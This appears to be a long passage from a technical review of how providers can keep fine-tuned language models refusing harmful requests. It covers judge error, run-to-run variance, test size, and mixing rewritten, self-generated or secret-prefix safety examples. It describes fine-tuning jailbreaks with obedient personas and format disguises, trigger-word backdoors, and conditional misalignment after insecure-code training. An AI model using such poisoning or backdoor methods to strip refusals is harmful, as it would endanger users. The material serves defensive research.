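The fine-tuned Mistral judge had an advantage, since its training labels came from the same project and followed the same definition of fulfillment. Even so, a kappa of 0.81 with these proportions means that it disagreed with people on about 8 percent of answers. That is a lot for a provider trying to measure a harmful compliance rate of 2 percent. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the fraction of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the fraction of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

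$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a fraction $p = 0.02$ of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags a fraction $s = 0.9$ of the harmful answers and $f = 0.03$ of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then 4.7 percent, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for all three models, the models can still be compared, because the judge's errors shrink the differences between them only slightly. The bigger problem is that fine-tuning changes how a model writes, which can change how often the judge errs.

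Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an example of this when they tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on ARC, where every answer is a single letter. The model then answered many harmful requests with single letters too, and Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers was 27.0 percent for the original model, 48.7 percent after ordinary LoRA training and 4.5 percent with SafeLoRA, a defense that adjusts the LoRA weights after training. But SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent, so an unknown part of that 44-point improvement may come from the model writing sentences again. Keyword matching would also count a reply of "B" as harmful, because it contains no apology. To expose such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, alongside every safety score.

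Keyword matching may also favor safety mixing. If all the provider's refusals use the same few phrases, the mixed model will tend to refuse in exactly the words the judge matches, while the customer-only model may refuse in words the judge misses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment of judges. Its authors compared four published judges with 6,642 human-verified labels, mostly for answers produced under attacks designed to get past refusals, and found that the judges performed on average only slightly better than chance. However, the labelers saw only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the comparison leaves out plain refusals, which are much easier to judge and make up most of an ordinary before-and-after test. The authors suggest multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the fraction of flagged answers that people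 also consider harmful. Measuring precision takes little work when the rate is low. If the judge flags 24 answers out of 500, somebody can read all 24. They should also read a sample of the rest for harmful answers that the judge missed.

### Variation between runs

Fraser and colleagues tested how much a safety score varies with unimportant changes to the fine-tuning procedure. They tuned two small models with public weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each job with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five epochs. Together with a further experiment on answers written by Llama itself, this produced 150 tuned models, which they tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts with the fine-tuned Mistral judge.

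Both models became substantially more compliant on both datasets, but the size of the increase varied considerably with the random seed. At the extreme, Llama's harmful compliance rate after four epochs on Dolly was 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. A researcher who trained each model only once could have gotten 82 percent without a defense and 73 percent with an ineffective one, then reported a nine-point improvement. Rates near 2 percent have less room to vary, but a single run is still weak evidence for a small effect. The rates that Qi and colleagues measured with 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples in the Alpaca mix differed by at most 2.4 points, or about eight of their 330 test prompts, which is almost no evidence about which amount works best.

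Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.) When asked for a racist insult, one tuned Llama scolded the user in one run and wrote the insult in another. The Llama models were also more compliant on average at 0.7 than at zero, but temperature made no clear difference to Mistral. If customers can set the temperature, testing only at zero may miss harmful answers that their users will get.

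Studies also disagree about how the number of epochs affects safety. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance stayed level or rose after the first epoch. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who trained four models on narrower tasks, found that safety usually worsened in the first two epochs and then improved. Nobody has a good explanation for the recovery yet. When researchers compare models from different epochs, the result can depend heavily on which epochs they choose.

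Fraser and colleagues kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but trained Llama on its own answers. Harmful compliance ended up much lower than after training on the original answers, so the mechanics of LoRA training can't account for most of the damage to refusals. The damage depends on how far the new answers differ from what the model would have written anyway, which fits the forgetting explanation.

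They also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and found that the tuned models were safer than the original, which is the opposite of the usual effect. They suspected that OpenAI had added some protection during training or when the model answers. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported statement that it trains only on the customer's data, unless the protection lies outside the training. Without access to the weights, outside researchers can't tell whether the model itself is safer or has a filter around it.

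### How many prompts a test needs

Even with a perfect judge, a test of 500 prompts is imprecise at low rates. Suppose a tuned model gives 10 harmful answers, so that $\hat{p} = 0.02$ and $n = 500$. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

A model that gives 10 harmful answers to 500 prompts has a measured rate of 2 percent and a 95 percent confidence interval ($z = 1.96$) from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent. A second model with 15 harmful answers has a measured rate of 3 percent and an interval from about 1.8 to 4.9 percent, so a provider can't tell the two apart from this test. Comparing the models prompt by prompt helps, but not enough. Even if the second model fulfilled the same 10 requests and five more, chance alone would put all five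 differences in the same direction about one time in 16. A provider would need about 3,800 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 2 and 3 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

This matters for any provider that releases models only if they pass a test. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *GradShield* that the provider tune the model, release it if its safety score is high enough, and otherwise remove suspicious examples and try again. They assume the safety test is accurate. If the limit were 12 harmful answers out of 500, a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 3 percent would pass about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 2 percent would fail about one time in five.

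Using more test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. This variation doesn't matter when a provider is deciding whether to release one model, because it can test that model directly. But to decide whether to use safety mixing on every job, the provider also needs to test several seeds and several customer tasks.

### What SafeTuneBed standardizes

Results are hard to compare because researchers each choose their own tests. Hossain and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of 24 recent defenses were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used. Their toolkit, SafeTuneBed, standardizes seven customer tasks: sentiment, news topics, math, dialogue summaries, database queries, and general instructions from Alpaca and Dolly. Each task comes in a benign version and in versions where 5 or 30 percent of the examples are harmful. They demonstrate the toolkit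 on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with published LoRA settings for each task.

SafeTuneBed then runs the same tests on every tuned model. It uses keyword matching to check answers to AdvBench and to Qi and colleagues' policy-based prompts, and has GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of 150 answers from each set on a scale from 1 to 5. It also measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

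In the demonstration, a defense called Lisa did best when 30 percent of the data was harmful, but on benign data its attack success rate reached 39 percent, compared with at most 25 percent for ordinary LoRA training. An average over both conditions would have hidden this difference. However, these rates come from keyword matching, and two of the tasks train the model to answer with short labels, so some answers counted as compliance may not be. The toolkit's listed test suites also lack an over-refusal test and a score on the customer's own task. A provider would have to add both to judge safety mixing.

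### Testing in the customer's format, on unfamiliar prompts

Standard test sets use plain requests with no system prompt, but the customer's users will reach the model through the customer's system prompt, often in a fixed format. Small differences in wording can matter. Xie and colleagues found that technical vocabulary raised harmful compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models they tested, while phrasing requests as questions lowered it slightly in most.

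Fine-tuning can make a model's behavior depend much more on format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways unrelated to code. The rate was 22.3 percent when they used a system prompt to request answers in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task. A provider that tested only the standard questions would have missed this. The length of the test prompt can also affect scores for emergent misalignment.

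The provider should therefore run its tests twice, once in the standard form and once with the customer's system prompt and format. For a model that answers only with letters, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests to match. A request for a scam email could become a multiple-choice question about which of four messages would be most likely to make a pensioner reveal her card number. This also gives the judge an answer it can interpret.

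The test prompts must also differ from the safety data that the provider mixes in. Otherwise a model could pass by memorizing which requests to refuse, even if it would comply with other harmful requests. Public datasets with different names can still share prompts. Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench partly from ten earlier datasets, and 26 of its 440 prompts are identical to prompts in those sets. Rewording can hide further overlap, so a provider should search for close paraphrases as well as exact copies. A more demanding check is to leave an entire category, such as fraud, out of the safety data and see whether the model trained on the mix still refuses requests in that category.

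## Choosing or writing the safety examples

The simplest source of safety data is a fixed set of harmful requests paired with refusals, which the provider adds to every job. Qi and colleagues used such a set in 2023. A provider can also rewrite the examples to resemble each customer's data, have the original model write the answers, or attach a secret piece of text to the safety examples during training and then to every request the fine-tuned model receives.

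| Safety data | Harmful requests | Answers | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Plain requests, the same for every customer | Refusals from people or any model | Only the set itself |
| Rewritten | The same requests in the customer's format | The same refusals, fitted to that format | Some of the customer's examples, and a model to do the rewriting |
| Self-generated | Requests that the original model produces | The original model's answers, corrected where harmful | A reliable judge |
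| Marked | Plain requests with a secret prefix | Refusals | Control over every request to the tuned model |

### Why generic refusals can fail

Suppose a customer's examples are all multiple-choice questions, and the provider adds generic safety examples that pair harmful plain instructions with refusals. A model can do well on both by refusing harmful instructions and answering every multiple-choice question, including harmful ones. No training example is a harmful multiple-choice question, so the training loss doesn't increase if the model stops refusing them. The generic examples therefore penalize answering harmful plain requests, but not harmful requests that look like the customer's data.

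Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the GSM8K math problems in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). In some runs they added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers, which Bianchi and colleagues had assembled. They then tested the models on 400 direct harmful requests and on 100 requests that begin like a math problem. One starts with the price of beer for a party and ends by asking for a post that invites friends to a drunk-driving competition.

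| Harmful test requests | Original model | Trained on GSM8K | GSM8K plus generic safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75% | 11.0% | 0.25% |
| Disguised as math problems | 4% | 22% | 14% |

The safety data more than reversed the damage on direct requests, which resemble the safety data in style, but removed less than half of the increase on disguised ones. The exact figures deserve little weight because the mixed model comes from a single run and all 100 disguised prompts lead up to much the same request. But the gap was similar with two other prompt templates (the fixed text around a user's message), where the original model fulfilled at most 4 percent of the disguised requests and the mixed models 12 or 13 percent.

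### Rewriting the examples in the customer's format

If format separates the two sets of examples, the provider can remove the difference. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) give another model, such as GPT-3.5, four of the customer's examples and one harmful request with its refusal. They ask it to combine the request and refusal into a new example that matches the customer's style and phrasing but keeps the content of the refusal.

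Here is how this could work for a customer whose data resembles PIQA, a public dataset of everyday practical problems with two possible solutions each:

| Example | Request | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own | Goal: stop a tall bookshelf from tipping over. A. Fix it to the wall with a bracket. B. Put the heaviest books on the top shelf. Answer A or B. | A |
| Generic safety example | Write an email that tricks my neighbor into revealing his bank password. | I can't help with that. Tricking someone into revealing a password is fraud. |
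| Rewritten safety example | Goal: get a neighbor's bank password by email. A. Pretend to be his bank. B. Pretend to be his employer. Answer A or B. | Neither. I can't help with this, because tricking someone into revealing a password is fraud. |
| Harmless counterpart | Goal: check whether an email really came from your bank. A. Call the number on your bank card. B. Click the link in the email. Answer A or B. | A |

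The refusal has to break the customer's format. If the rewriting model kept the format and gave "A" as the target, the provider would be training the customer's model to help with fraud. Adding a third option, "C. Refuse", wouldn't help either, because the model might learn to refuse only when that option is offered. The harmless counterpart is an addition to the published method. Without examples like it, every multiple-choice question about banks and passwords in the training set might end in a refusal.

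Eiras and colleagues tested the idea mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven public datasets with definite right answers. They trained on each dataset in its usual format, as an honest customer would, and in three altered versions that an attacker might use. These versions added the obedient persona from Qi and colleagues' attack, turned each question into a command with a full-sentence answer, or did both. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61 percent of the examples in any version, so screening the uploads would have helped little.

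The next table shows harmful compliance rates on AdvBench after training on PIQA with safety data mixed in at 50 percent. The generic data was again the set by Bianchi and colleagues.

| Format of the customer data | No safety data | Generic | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual format with persona | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Commands | 64.4% | 42.9% | 0.2% |
| Commands with persona | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |

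The results on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, were similar. Generic data lowered the worst rate from 84.4 to 63.5 percent, and rewritten data lowered it to zero. On MMLU, generic data lowered the rate from 51.9 to 5.6 percent, but the same model still complied 43 percent of the time on a second test set of harmful questions, compared with 5 percent for the model with rewritten data. Rewritten data was also effective in small amounts. On PIQA, a mixing rate of 1 percent usually brought harmful compliance below 5 percent, while generic data never brought compliance on the commands with persona below 40 percent at any mixing rate up to 50 percent.

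Rewriting the safety examples reduced accuracy only slightly for honest customers. In the usual format, PIQA accuracy was 81.2 percent without safety data, 82.2 with the generic set and 80.6 with the rewritten one. On HellaSwag and MMLU, both kinds of safety data lowered accuracy by a little under two points. Over-refusal is more of a concern. On 50 harmless questions from XSTest, models trained with rewritten data typically refused more often than models trained with other safety data. All of them refused less often than the original Llama-2, but that model refused 78 percent of the questions, so a lower rate can still be too high.

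The researchers also tuned GPT-3.5 on PIQA through OpenAI's service, with a mixing rate of 10 percent. The persona raised harmful compliance to 56.0 percent. Generic safety examples reduced it to 23.9 percent, and rewritten ones reduced it to zero.

These results show only a limited amount about honest customers, because training on the usual format (the first row of the PIQA table) did no measurable damage and left nothing for either kind of safety data to repair. Lyu and colleagues did find damage from ordinary math problems, but they trained for six epochs instead of one and at five times the learning rate. The evidence for rewriting is therefore strongest for disguised attacks. For honest customers, it comes mostly from the math-problem test, where generic data fell short. Nobody has shown that rewritten data would have closed that gap, although it seems likely.

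How a provider picks examples from its set can also matter. Eiras and colleagues also tried using only the 100 longest safety examples, because earlier work had found long examples especially effective for instruction training. When they trained Llama-3-8B on PIQA in its usual format, adding these examples raised harmful compliance from 0 to 39.4 percent. They don't explain the increase, but it is a good reason to test a selection rule before relying on it.

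A single generic refusal is sometimes enough to restore safety after fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, which raised its harmful compliance rate from 0 to 15.4 percent. They then trained it for ten more epochs on one example, a request to bypass security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. This returned the rate to zero without lowering the task score. An algorithm had selected the example from 256 candidates. Because this repair came after customer training, the refusal didn't have to compete with the customer's examples, whereas in safety mixing it would. The tests used standard harmful requests, so they would probably have missed a failure limited to the customer's format. The study's listed measures don't include over-refusal, an obvious risk when training ends with ten passes over the same refusal.

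### Letting the original model write the answers

Developers rarely release the data they used for safety training, even when they release the weights. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) therefore has the model generate a substitute. A provider presumably still has its original data, but it may also want to generate a substitute, because human feedback produces comparisons between answers, not a ready-made set of refusals, and some records may come from earlier models with a different style.

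Fang and colleagues' method relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data. They tell the model that it refused a specific request on some topic, such as theft or hate speech, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the beginning of the model's reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so that the model continues with a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, for a total of 19,456 attempts. The original model then answers each request as if a user had sent it.

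The researchers next filter the requests in three ways:

- They use a small language model to compute each request's perplexity and discard the lowest and highest 5 percent, which tend to be trivial or garbled.
- They compare the requests by meaning and keep only one of any pair that is nearly identical.
- They discard requests that have little to do with their assigned topic.

Finally, they use a judge called WildGuard to look for harmful answers, which usually make up less than 10 percent of the set. They resend those requests with a note that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse it, then replace the old answers with the new ones. When they mix the data, they draw half the safety examples from these corrected cases if there are enough. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and the provider can reuse the result for every customer who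 fine-tunes the same model.

#### The formal argument

Let $q$ be the distribution of requests in the original safety data and $t_x$ the distribution of its target answers to request $x$. The synthetic data has its own distribution of requests, $\hat{q}$, and its answers to request $x$ come from the original model's distribution, $p_x$. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from $P$. It is zero when they are identical and large when $Q$ gives low probability to things that $P$ often produces. Each dataset's overall distribution is a product of a request part and an answer part, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two datasets splits into a sum:

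$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{synthetic}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \hat{q}) + \sum_x q(x)\, \mathrm{KL}(t_x \,\|\, p_x)$$

The first term is small if the synthetic requests resemble the original ones. The second is small if the model's answers to the original requests resemble those in its training data, which the original training was meant to achieve. Fang and colleagues combine this with an earlier theoretical result to bound how much safety a model can lose. For a safety share of $r$, the bound has one part proportional to $(1-r)/r$ and others that grow with the two mismatches.

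This explains why synthetic data could work, but it doesn't guarantee any particular harmful compliance rate, because the constants in the bound are unknown. OLMo 2 was the only one of Fang and colleagues' four models with public training data, so they could compare its synthetic and original safety data directly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the synthetic requests scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. The synthetic data is clearly closer to the original, but it still differs enough that calling the mismatch between requests minimal, as Fang and colleagues do, seems too strong.

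#### Results

Fang and colleagues tuned the four models on five tasks, including math and medical questions, with a safety share of 10 percent. The table shows the average percentage of the models' answers that WildGuard judged harmful on four safety test sets. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, and the researchers removed every answer labeled unsafe before using them.

| Model | Before tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated |
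|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

A public dataset isn't worth mixing in just because its description includes the word "safety". In the BeaverTails column, three of the four models did much worse than with no added data, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy, poorly verified examples. The self-generated data helped every model, though Aegis did slightly better on Mistral.

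OLMo 2's original safety data gave a rate of 0.60 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for the self-generated data. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so the two were roughly equal. This is still a good result for the self-generated data, because the original data includes training examples from two of the four collections that supplied the test requests.

However, with Llama 3, the raw synthetic data reduced the harmful rate only from 6.28 to 5.91 percent. Filtering the requests made no real difference, and leaving out the harmful answers brought the rate to 4.99 percent. Replacing the harmful answers with refusals brought it to 0.58 percent. Most of the benefit for Llama 3 therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously fulfilled. The formal argument doesn't cover the substituted refusals, since the original model wouldn't normally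 have given them.

These corrections may also cause over-refusal, which the researchers didn't test for. One of their examples of a harmful answer is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider this a good answer, and a customer that runs a writing service would not want it replaced. The researchers also used WildGuard both to choose which answers to correct and to score the finished models, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that WildGuard scores well. Mistral's average accuracy fell by about nine points on a pronoun task and four on medical questions, but these scores varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain.

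#### Why a model's own answers may disturb it less

For a given request $x$, the average cross-entropy loss on answers sampled from the original model's distribution $p_x$ is

$$H(p_x) + \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, p'_x)$$

where $p'_x$ is the distribution of the model's answers during tuning. The entropy $H$ measures how varied the original model's answers are, and tuning doesn't change it. The second term is zero as long as the tuned model gives every answer the same probability as the original. At the start of training, self-generated examples therefore have no average effect on the weights. They begin to push back only when the customer's data changes how the model answers these requests.

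Training on a refusal from another source changes the model's weights from the first step, even if the model already refuses the request reliably, because the loss falls if the model adopts the other writer's openings, length and tone. Adopting them doesn't make the model safer, and the same weight changes may affect its other answers.

The evidence for this advantage is mostly indirect. Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers to ordinary questions did much less damage than training on answers from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues suggest the same mechanism as one reason their data slightly outperformed OLMo 2's original data, but they didn't isolate the cause. Task accuracy was about the same with self-generated data as with the public datasets. When the original model's answer is harmful, the provider shouldn't preserve it and has to accept some disturbance from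 the corrected examples.

### Marking the safety examples with a secret prefix

Rewriting makes the safety examples hard to distinguish from the customer's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, did the reverse. Their method, known as BackdoorAlign, puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before the system prompt of every safety example. If $z$ is the prefix, training minimizes

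$$\sum_{\text{customer}} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) \; + \sum_{\text{safety}} -\log p(a_j \mid z\, s_j, u_j)$$

The model learns to associate the prefix with refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the same prefix to every request, whether harmful or not. Qi and colleagues used the same mechanism to make a model comply with harmful requests, with three trigger words in place of the prefix. Here the provider plants the trigger, and it makes the model refuse.

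In 2024, Wang and colleagues used this to get a large effect from only 11 safety examples. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on those examples and 100 harmful ones, and judged the responses by keyword matching.

| | Original | Attack, no defense | 11 ordinary safety examples | 11 marked safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

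The protection depends on using the prefix in both the safety examples and the requests. Leaving it out of the test requests raised the Llama model's rate from 3.6 to 26.2 percent. Adding it to requests hardly helped when the model had been trained on safety examples without it. Readable prefixes worked somewhat less well than random tokens and were easier for users to guess.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the 11 examples. Using one harmful question from each of 11 policy categories gave the rate of 3.6 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for a random selection and 20.7 percent for questions that a language model wrote. This suggests that broad coverage helps, although the category questions had an advantage because they came from the same benchmark as the test questions.

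BackdoorAlign requires the provider to handle every request to the tuned model so that it can insert the prefix. The provider has to pay for processing 150 extra tokens per request and use the same prefix for as long as the model is in service. It also has to stop the model from revealing the prefix, since a customer who learned it could upload harmful examples that contain it. The method doesn't work if the customer can download the weights, because they can then run the model without the prefix. Safety tests also have to include the prefix, because users only encounter the model with it.

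Later results are less favorable. When Zhang and colleagues applied BackdoorAlign to GPT-4.1, tuned on database queries, it reduced harmful compliance from 12.4 to 3.9 percent but lowered the MMLU score from 86.4 to 84.3. On Llama-2, the task score fell from 99.4 to 91.5. Zhang and colleagues were comparing BackdoorAlign with their own method, so they had some interest in it doing poorly. But Wang and colleagues had also found a small drop on database queries, from 0.95 to 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ordinary safety examples lowered the score to 0.92, so the prefix may not be the main cause of the drop.

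### Adding a safety prompt only after training

A provider can also get some of this effect without a secret or any safety examples. Llama 2's developers recommended a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. Lyu and colleagues found that models stay safer if the provider adds this prompt only when people use the model, rather than during tuning as well. They call this approach "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

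They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with three random seeds per template and tested it on the 400 direct harmful requests.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful compliance | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

The original model's math accuracy was 20.3 percent without the safety prompt, so the safest combination kept most of the improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Its harmful compliance rate was 27.0 percent with the prompt during both fine-tuning and use, and 4.5 percent with the prompt only during use, while math accuracy was nearly the same. The 4.5 percent rate was still above the original model's 0.75 percent with the safety prompt.

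Lyu and colleagues don't claim to know why this works. A plausible explanation is that the customer's training mostly changes how the model behaves in the format of the training data. If every math problem comes with the safety prompt, the model gets thousands of examples of answering whatever follows that prompt. If the prompt never appears in training, the model mostly keeps its earlier association between the prompt and refusals. The method also helped with the harmful requests disguised as math problems. A model tuned without the safety prompt but tested with it fulfilled 5 percent of them, and adding generic safety data reduced this only to 4 percent.

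In a commercial service, the customer usually writes the system prompts for both training and use, so a provider using this method would have to insert its own safety prompt into every request to the tuned model. Honest customers would benefit with little downside. But an attacker could put a publicly known safety prompt into the training data and reproduce the result in the second row of the table, which would be harder to do with a secret prefix.

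### Selecting data for a new customer

These results suggest the following procedure for a dataset that the provider hasn't seen before. No study has tested the whole combination.

1. Once for each base model, build a generic set that covers all the categories of requests the model should refuse. Use the original model's own refusals where they are good, correct the harmful answers, and have people check that the corrections don't include requests like the novelist's. Add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, with the original model's helpful answers.
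2. Group the customer's examples by system prompt and layout. A dataset may contain several formats, and four examples drawn at random could miss one. Eiras and colleagues built a dataset from equal parts of their three attack formats, and rewritten data still reduced harmful compliance from 7.5 percent to zero, while generic data raised it to 27.9.
3. If the data consists of ordinary conversations, use the generic set. If it has a distinctive format, rewrite some harmful and harmless requests in each format, and keep some plain ones, since users may send those too.
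4. Have the original model answer the rewritten requests, so that the answers keep its own style. Eiras and colleagues let the rewriting model adapt the refusals, and Fang and colleagues didn't adapt requests to a customer's format, so this step combines two methods that have been tested only separately.
5. Check every rewritten example automatically and read a sample. The rewriting model may have made a harmful request innocent, in which case the refusal teaches over-refusal, or turned the refusal into an answer. Eiras and colleagues warn that an attacker could write training examples to cause such errors on purpose.
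6. Tune one model with the rewritten data and another with the same amount of generic data, and compare them on harmful and harmless requests in the customer's format. A provider can do this for a few typical formats instead of for every job.

The provider has to run the comparison in the last step on its own models. Most of the evidence for rewriting comes from Llama-2, and Li and colleagues found that a defense's success depends on the model's architecture and how much safety training the model has had.

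#### Reading the customer's data to imitate it

Using a few of the customer's examples as a guide when rewriting the safety examples creates new copies of the customer's data and new ways for it to leak, even though the provider already trains on that data.

If the provider sends the examples to another company's model for rewriting, that company receives data that the customer may have promised to keep private. The provider can avoid this by running the rewriting model on its own servers, under the same access and deletion rules as the training job.

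The rewriting model may also copy names, order numbers or distinctive phrases into the safety examples, which makes the tuned model train on them more often. According to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), an attacker with a few samples of someone's writing can often infer whether that person's data was in the training set just by sending requests to the tuned model. People whose examples share recognizable features, or who contributed a large part of the data, are among the most exposed. Removing duplicates reduces this risk, so careless rewriting that repeats people's details would increase it.

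The provider should also not reuse the rewritten examples for other customers, even though this would save money. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks that determine whether a given example was in a model's training data, describes fine-tuning as a suitable target because the datasets are smaller and often proprietary. If safety examples modeled on one company's support conversations were used to train a competitor's chatbot, someone could learn something about those conversations from the chatbot.

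A safer approach is to extract only the format. For the multiple-choice customer, a program could reduce the dataset to "Goal: [text]. A. [text]. B. [text]. Answer A or B." The rewriting model would see this template but not the customer's tone and vocabulary, and Eiras and colleagues' experiments don't show how much those contribute beyond the layout. Alternatively, the customer could supply a few invented examples, but the provider would have to check that they match the real data, because an attacker could submit misleading ones.

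Some customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may not allow even this. For them the provider can use the self-generated set and add a safety prompt after training, since neither requires anyone to read the customer's examples.

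## How much safety data to add and what it costs the customer

A provider has to decide how many safety examples to add to each fine-tuning job. Too few may not preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests, while too many can make it refuse harmless ones or do worse at the task the customer is paying for. Using a fixed percentage doesn't solve this problem, because 5 percent means hundreds of examples for a large dataset and almost none for a small one.

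### From a percentage to a number of examples

To reach a safety share of $s$ beside $n$ customer examples, the provider has to add

$$k = \frac{s}{1-s}\,n$$

safety examples. The division by $1-s$ accounts for the added examples, which also enlarge the total.

| Customer examples | 1% share | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 53 | 111 | 333 |
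| 10,000 | 101 | 526 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 5,263 | 11,111 | 33,333 |

OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples, so jobs of that size are not unusual. If a job that small gets fewer than three refusals, they can't represent the 44 categories of harmful request in SORRY-Bench. Small jobs can also make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised a Llama 3.1 model's harmful compliance rate from 0 to 67.0 percent, and training on 5,000 raised it to 67.9. The researchers had done the model's safety training themselves with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so a commercial model's refusals may be harder to remove. Still, if most of the damage can come from the first hundred examples, the safety data shouldn't shrink in proportion to the customer's file.

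Small jobs therefore need a minimum number of safety examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many. With 10 safety examples and the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the tuned model had a harmful score of 31.5, where lower is better. With the same 10 examples, a loss that compares the tuned model's output probabilities with the original model's brought the score down to 4.6. The ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples to do about as well. The experiments also adjusted the training updates to reduce conflict between safety and the customer's task, so plain mixing may need more examples.

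A minimum of 100 safety examples in a job with 50 customer examples would mean a safety share of 67 percent, which seems excessive. The provider can get the variety with a smaller share by drawing new safety examples in each epoch. Ten epochs over 50 customer examples amount to 500 presentations, and a 5 percent safety share adds 26 more, which can be 26 different requests instead of the same three repeated each epoch. Fitting in 100 different requests would take a share of about 17 percent.

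AWS gives similar advice for general data mixing on Nova Forge. When the customer's dataset is small, it suggests that the customer's data make up only 20 to 40 percent of the mix, though perhaps little or none of the rest is safety data.

### What changes the effective share

The number of epochs can unintentionally change the share of safety data. Suppose a customer with 10,000 examples chooses three epochs, and the provider's code repeats only the customer's file. The 526 safety examples then make up 1.7 percent of the training examples instead of 5 percent. If the code repeats the whole mix, the share stays at 5 percent, but the model trains on each refusal three times and is more likely to memorize its wording.

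When the training code averages the loss over all the target tokens in a batch, the weight of the safety data depends on the length of the responses. Suppose refusals are 30 tokens long and make up 5 percent of the examples. They are only 0.5 percent of the target tokens if the customer's answers are 300 tokens long, but 61 percent if those answers are single letters. The imbalance in the gradient may be smaller, because tokens that the model already predicts confidently contribute little. The provider can avoid this problem by averaging the loss within each example first, so that every example counts equally.

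Random sampling also leaves some batches without any safety examples. With a batch size of 32, this happens in about 19 percent of batches when safety data makes up 5 percent of the training mix, and in about 72 percent when it makes up 1 percent. A provider that wants steadier protection can reserve one or two places in every batch for safety examples.

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by a percentage, either. Fang and colleagues define the share within a fixed total, so a 30 percent share takes the place of 30 percent of the customer's examples. A provider would normally add its examples and keep all of the customer's. In both cases the share $r$ acts as a weight on the safety loss. Relative to the customer's average loss, the provider's counts

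$$\lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

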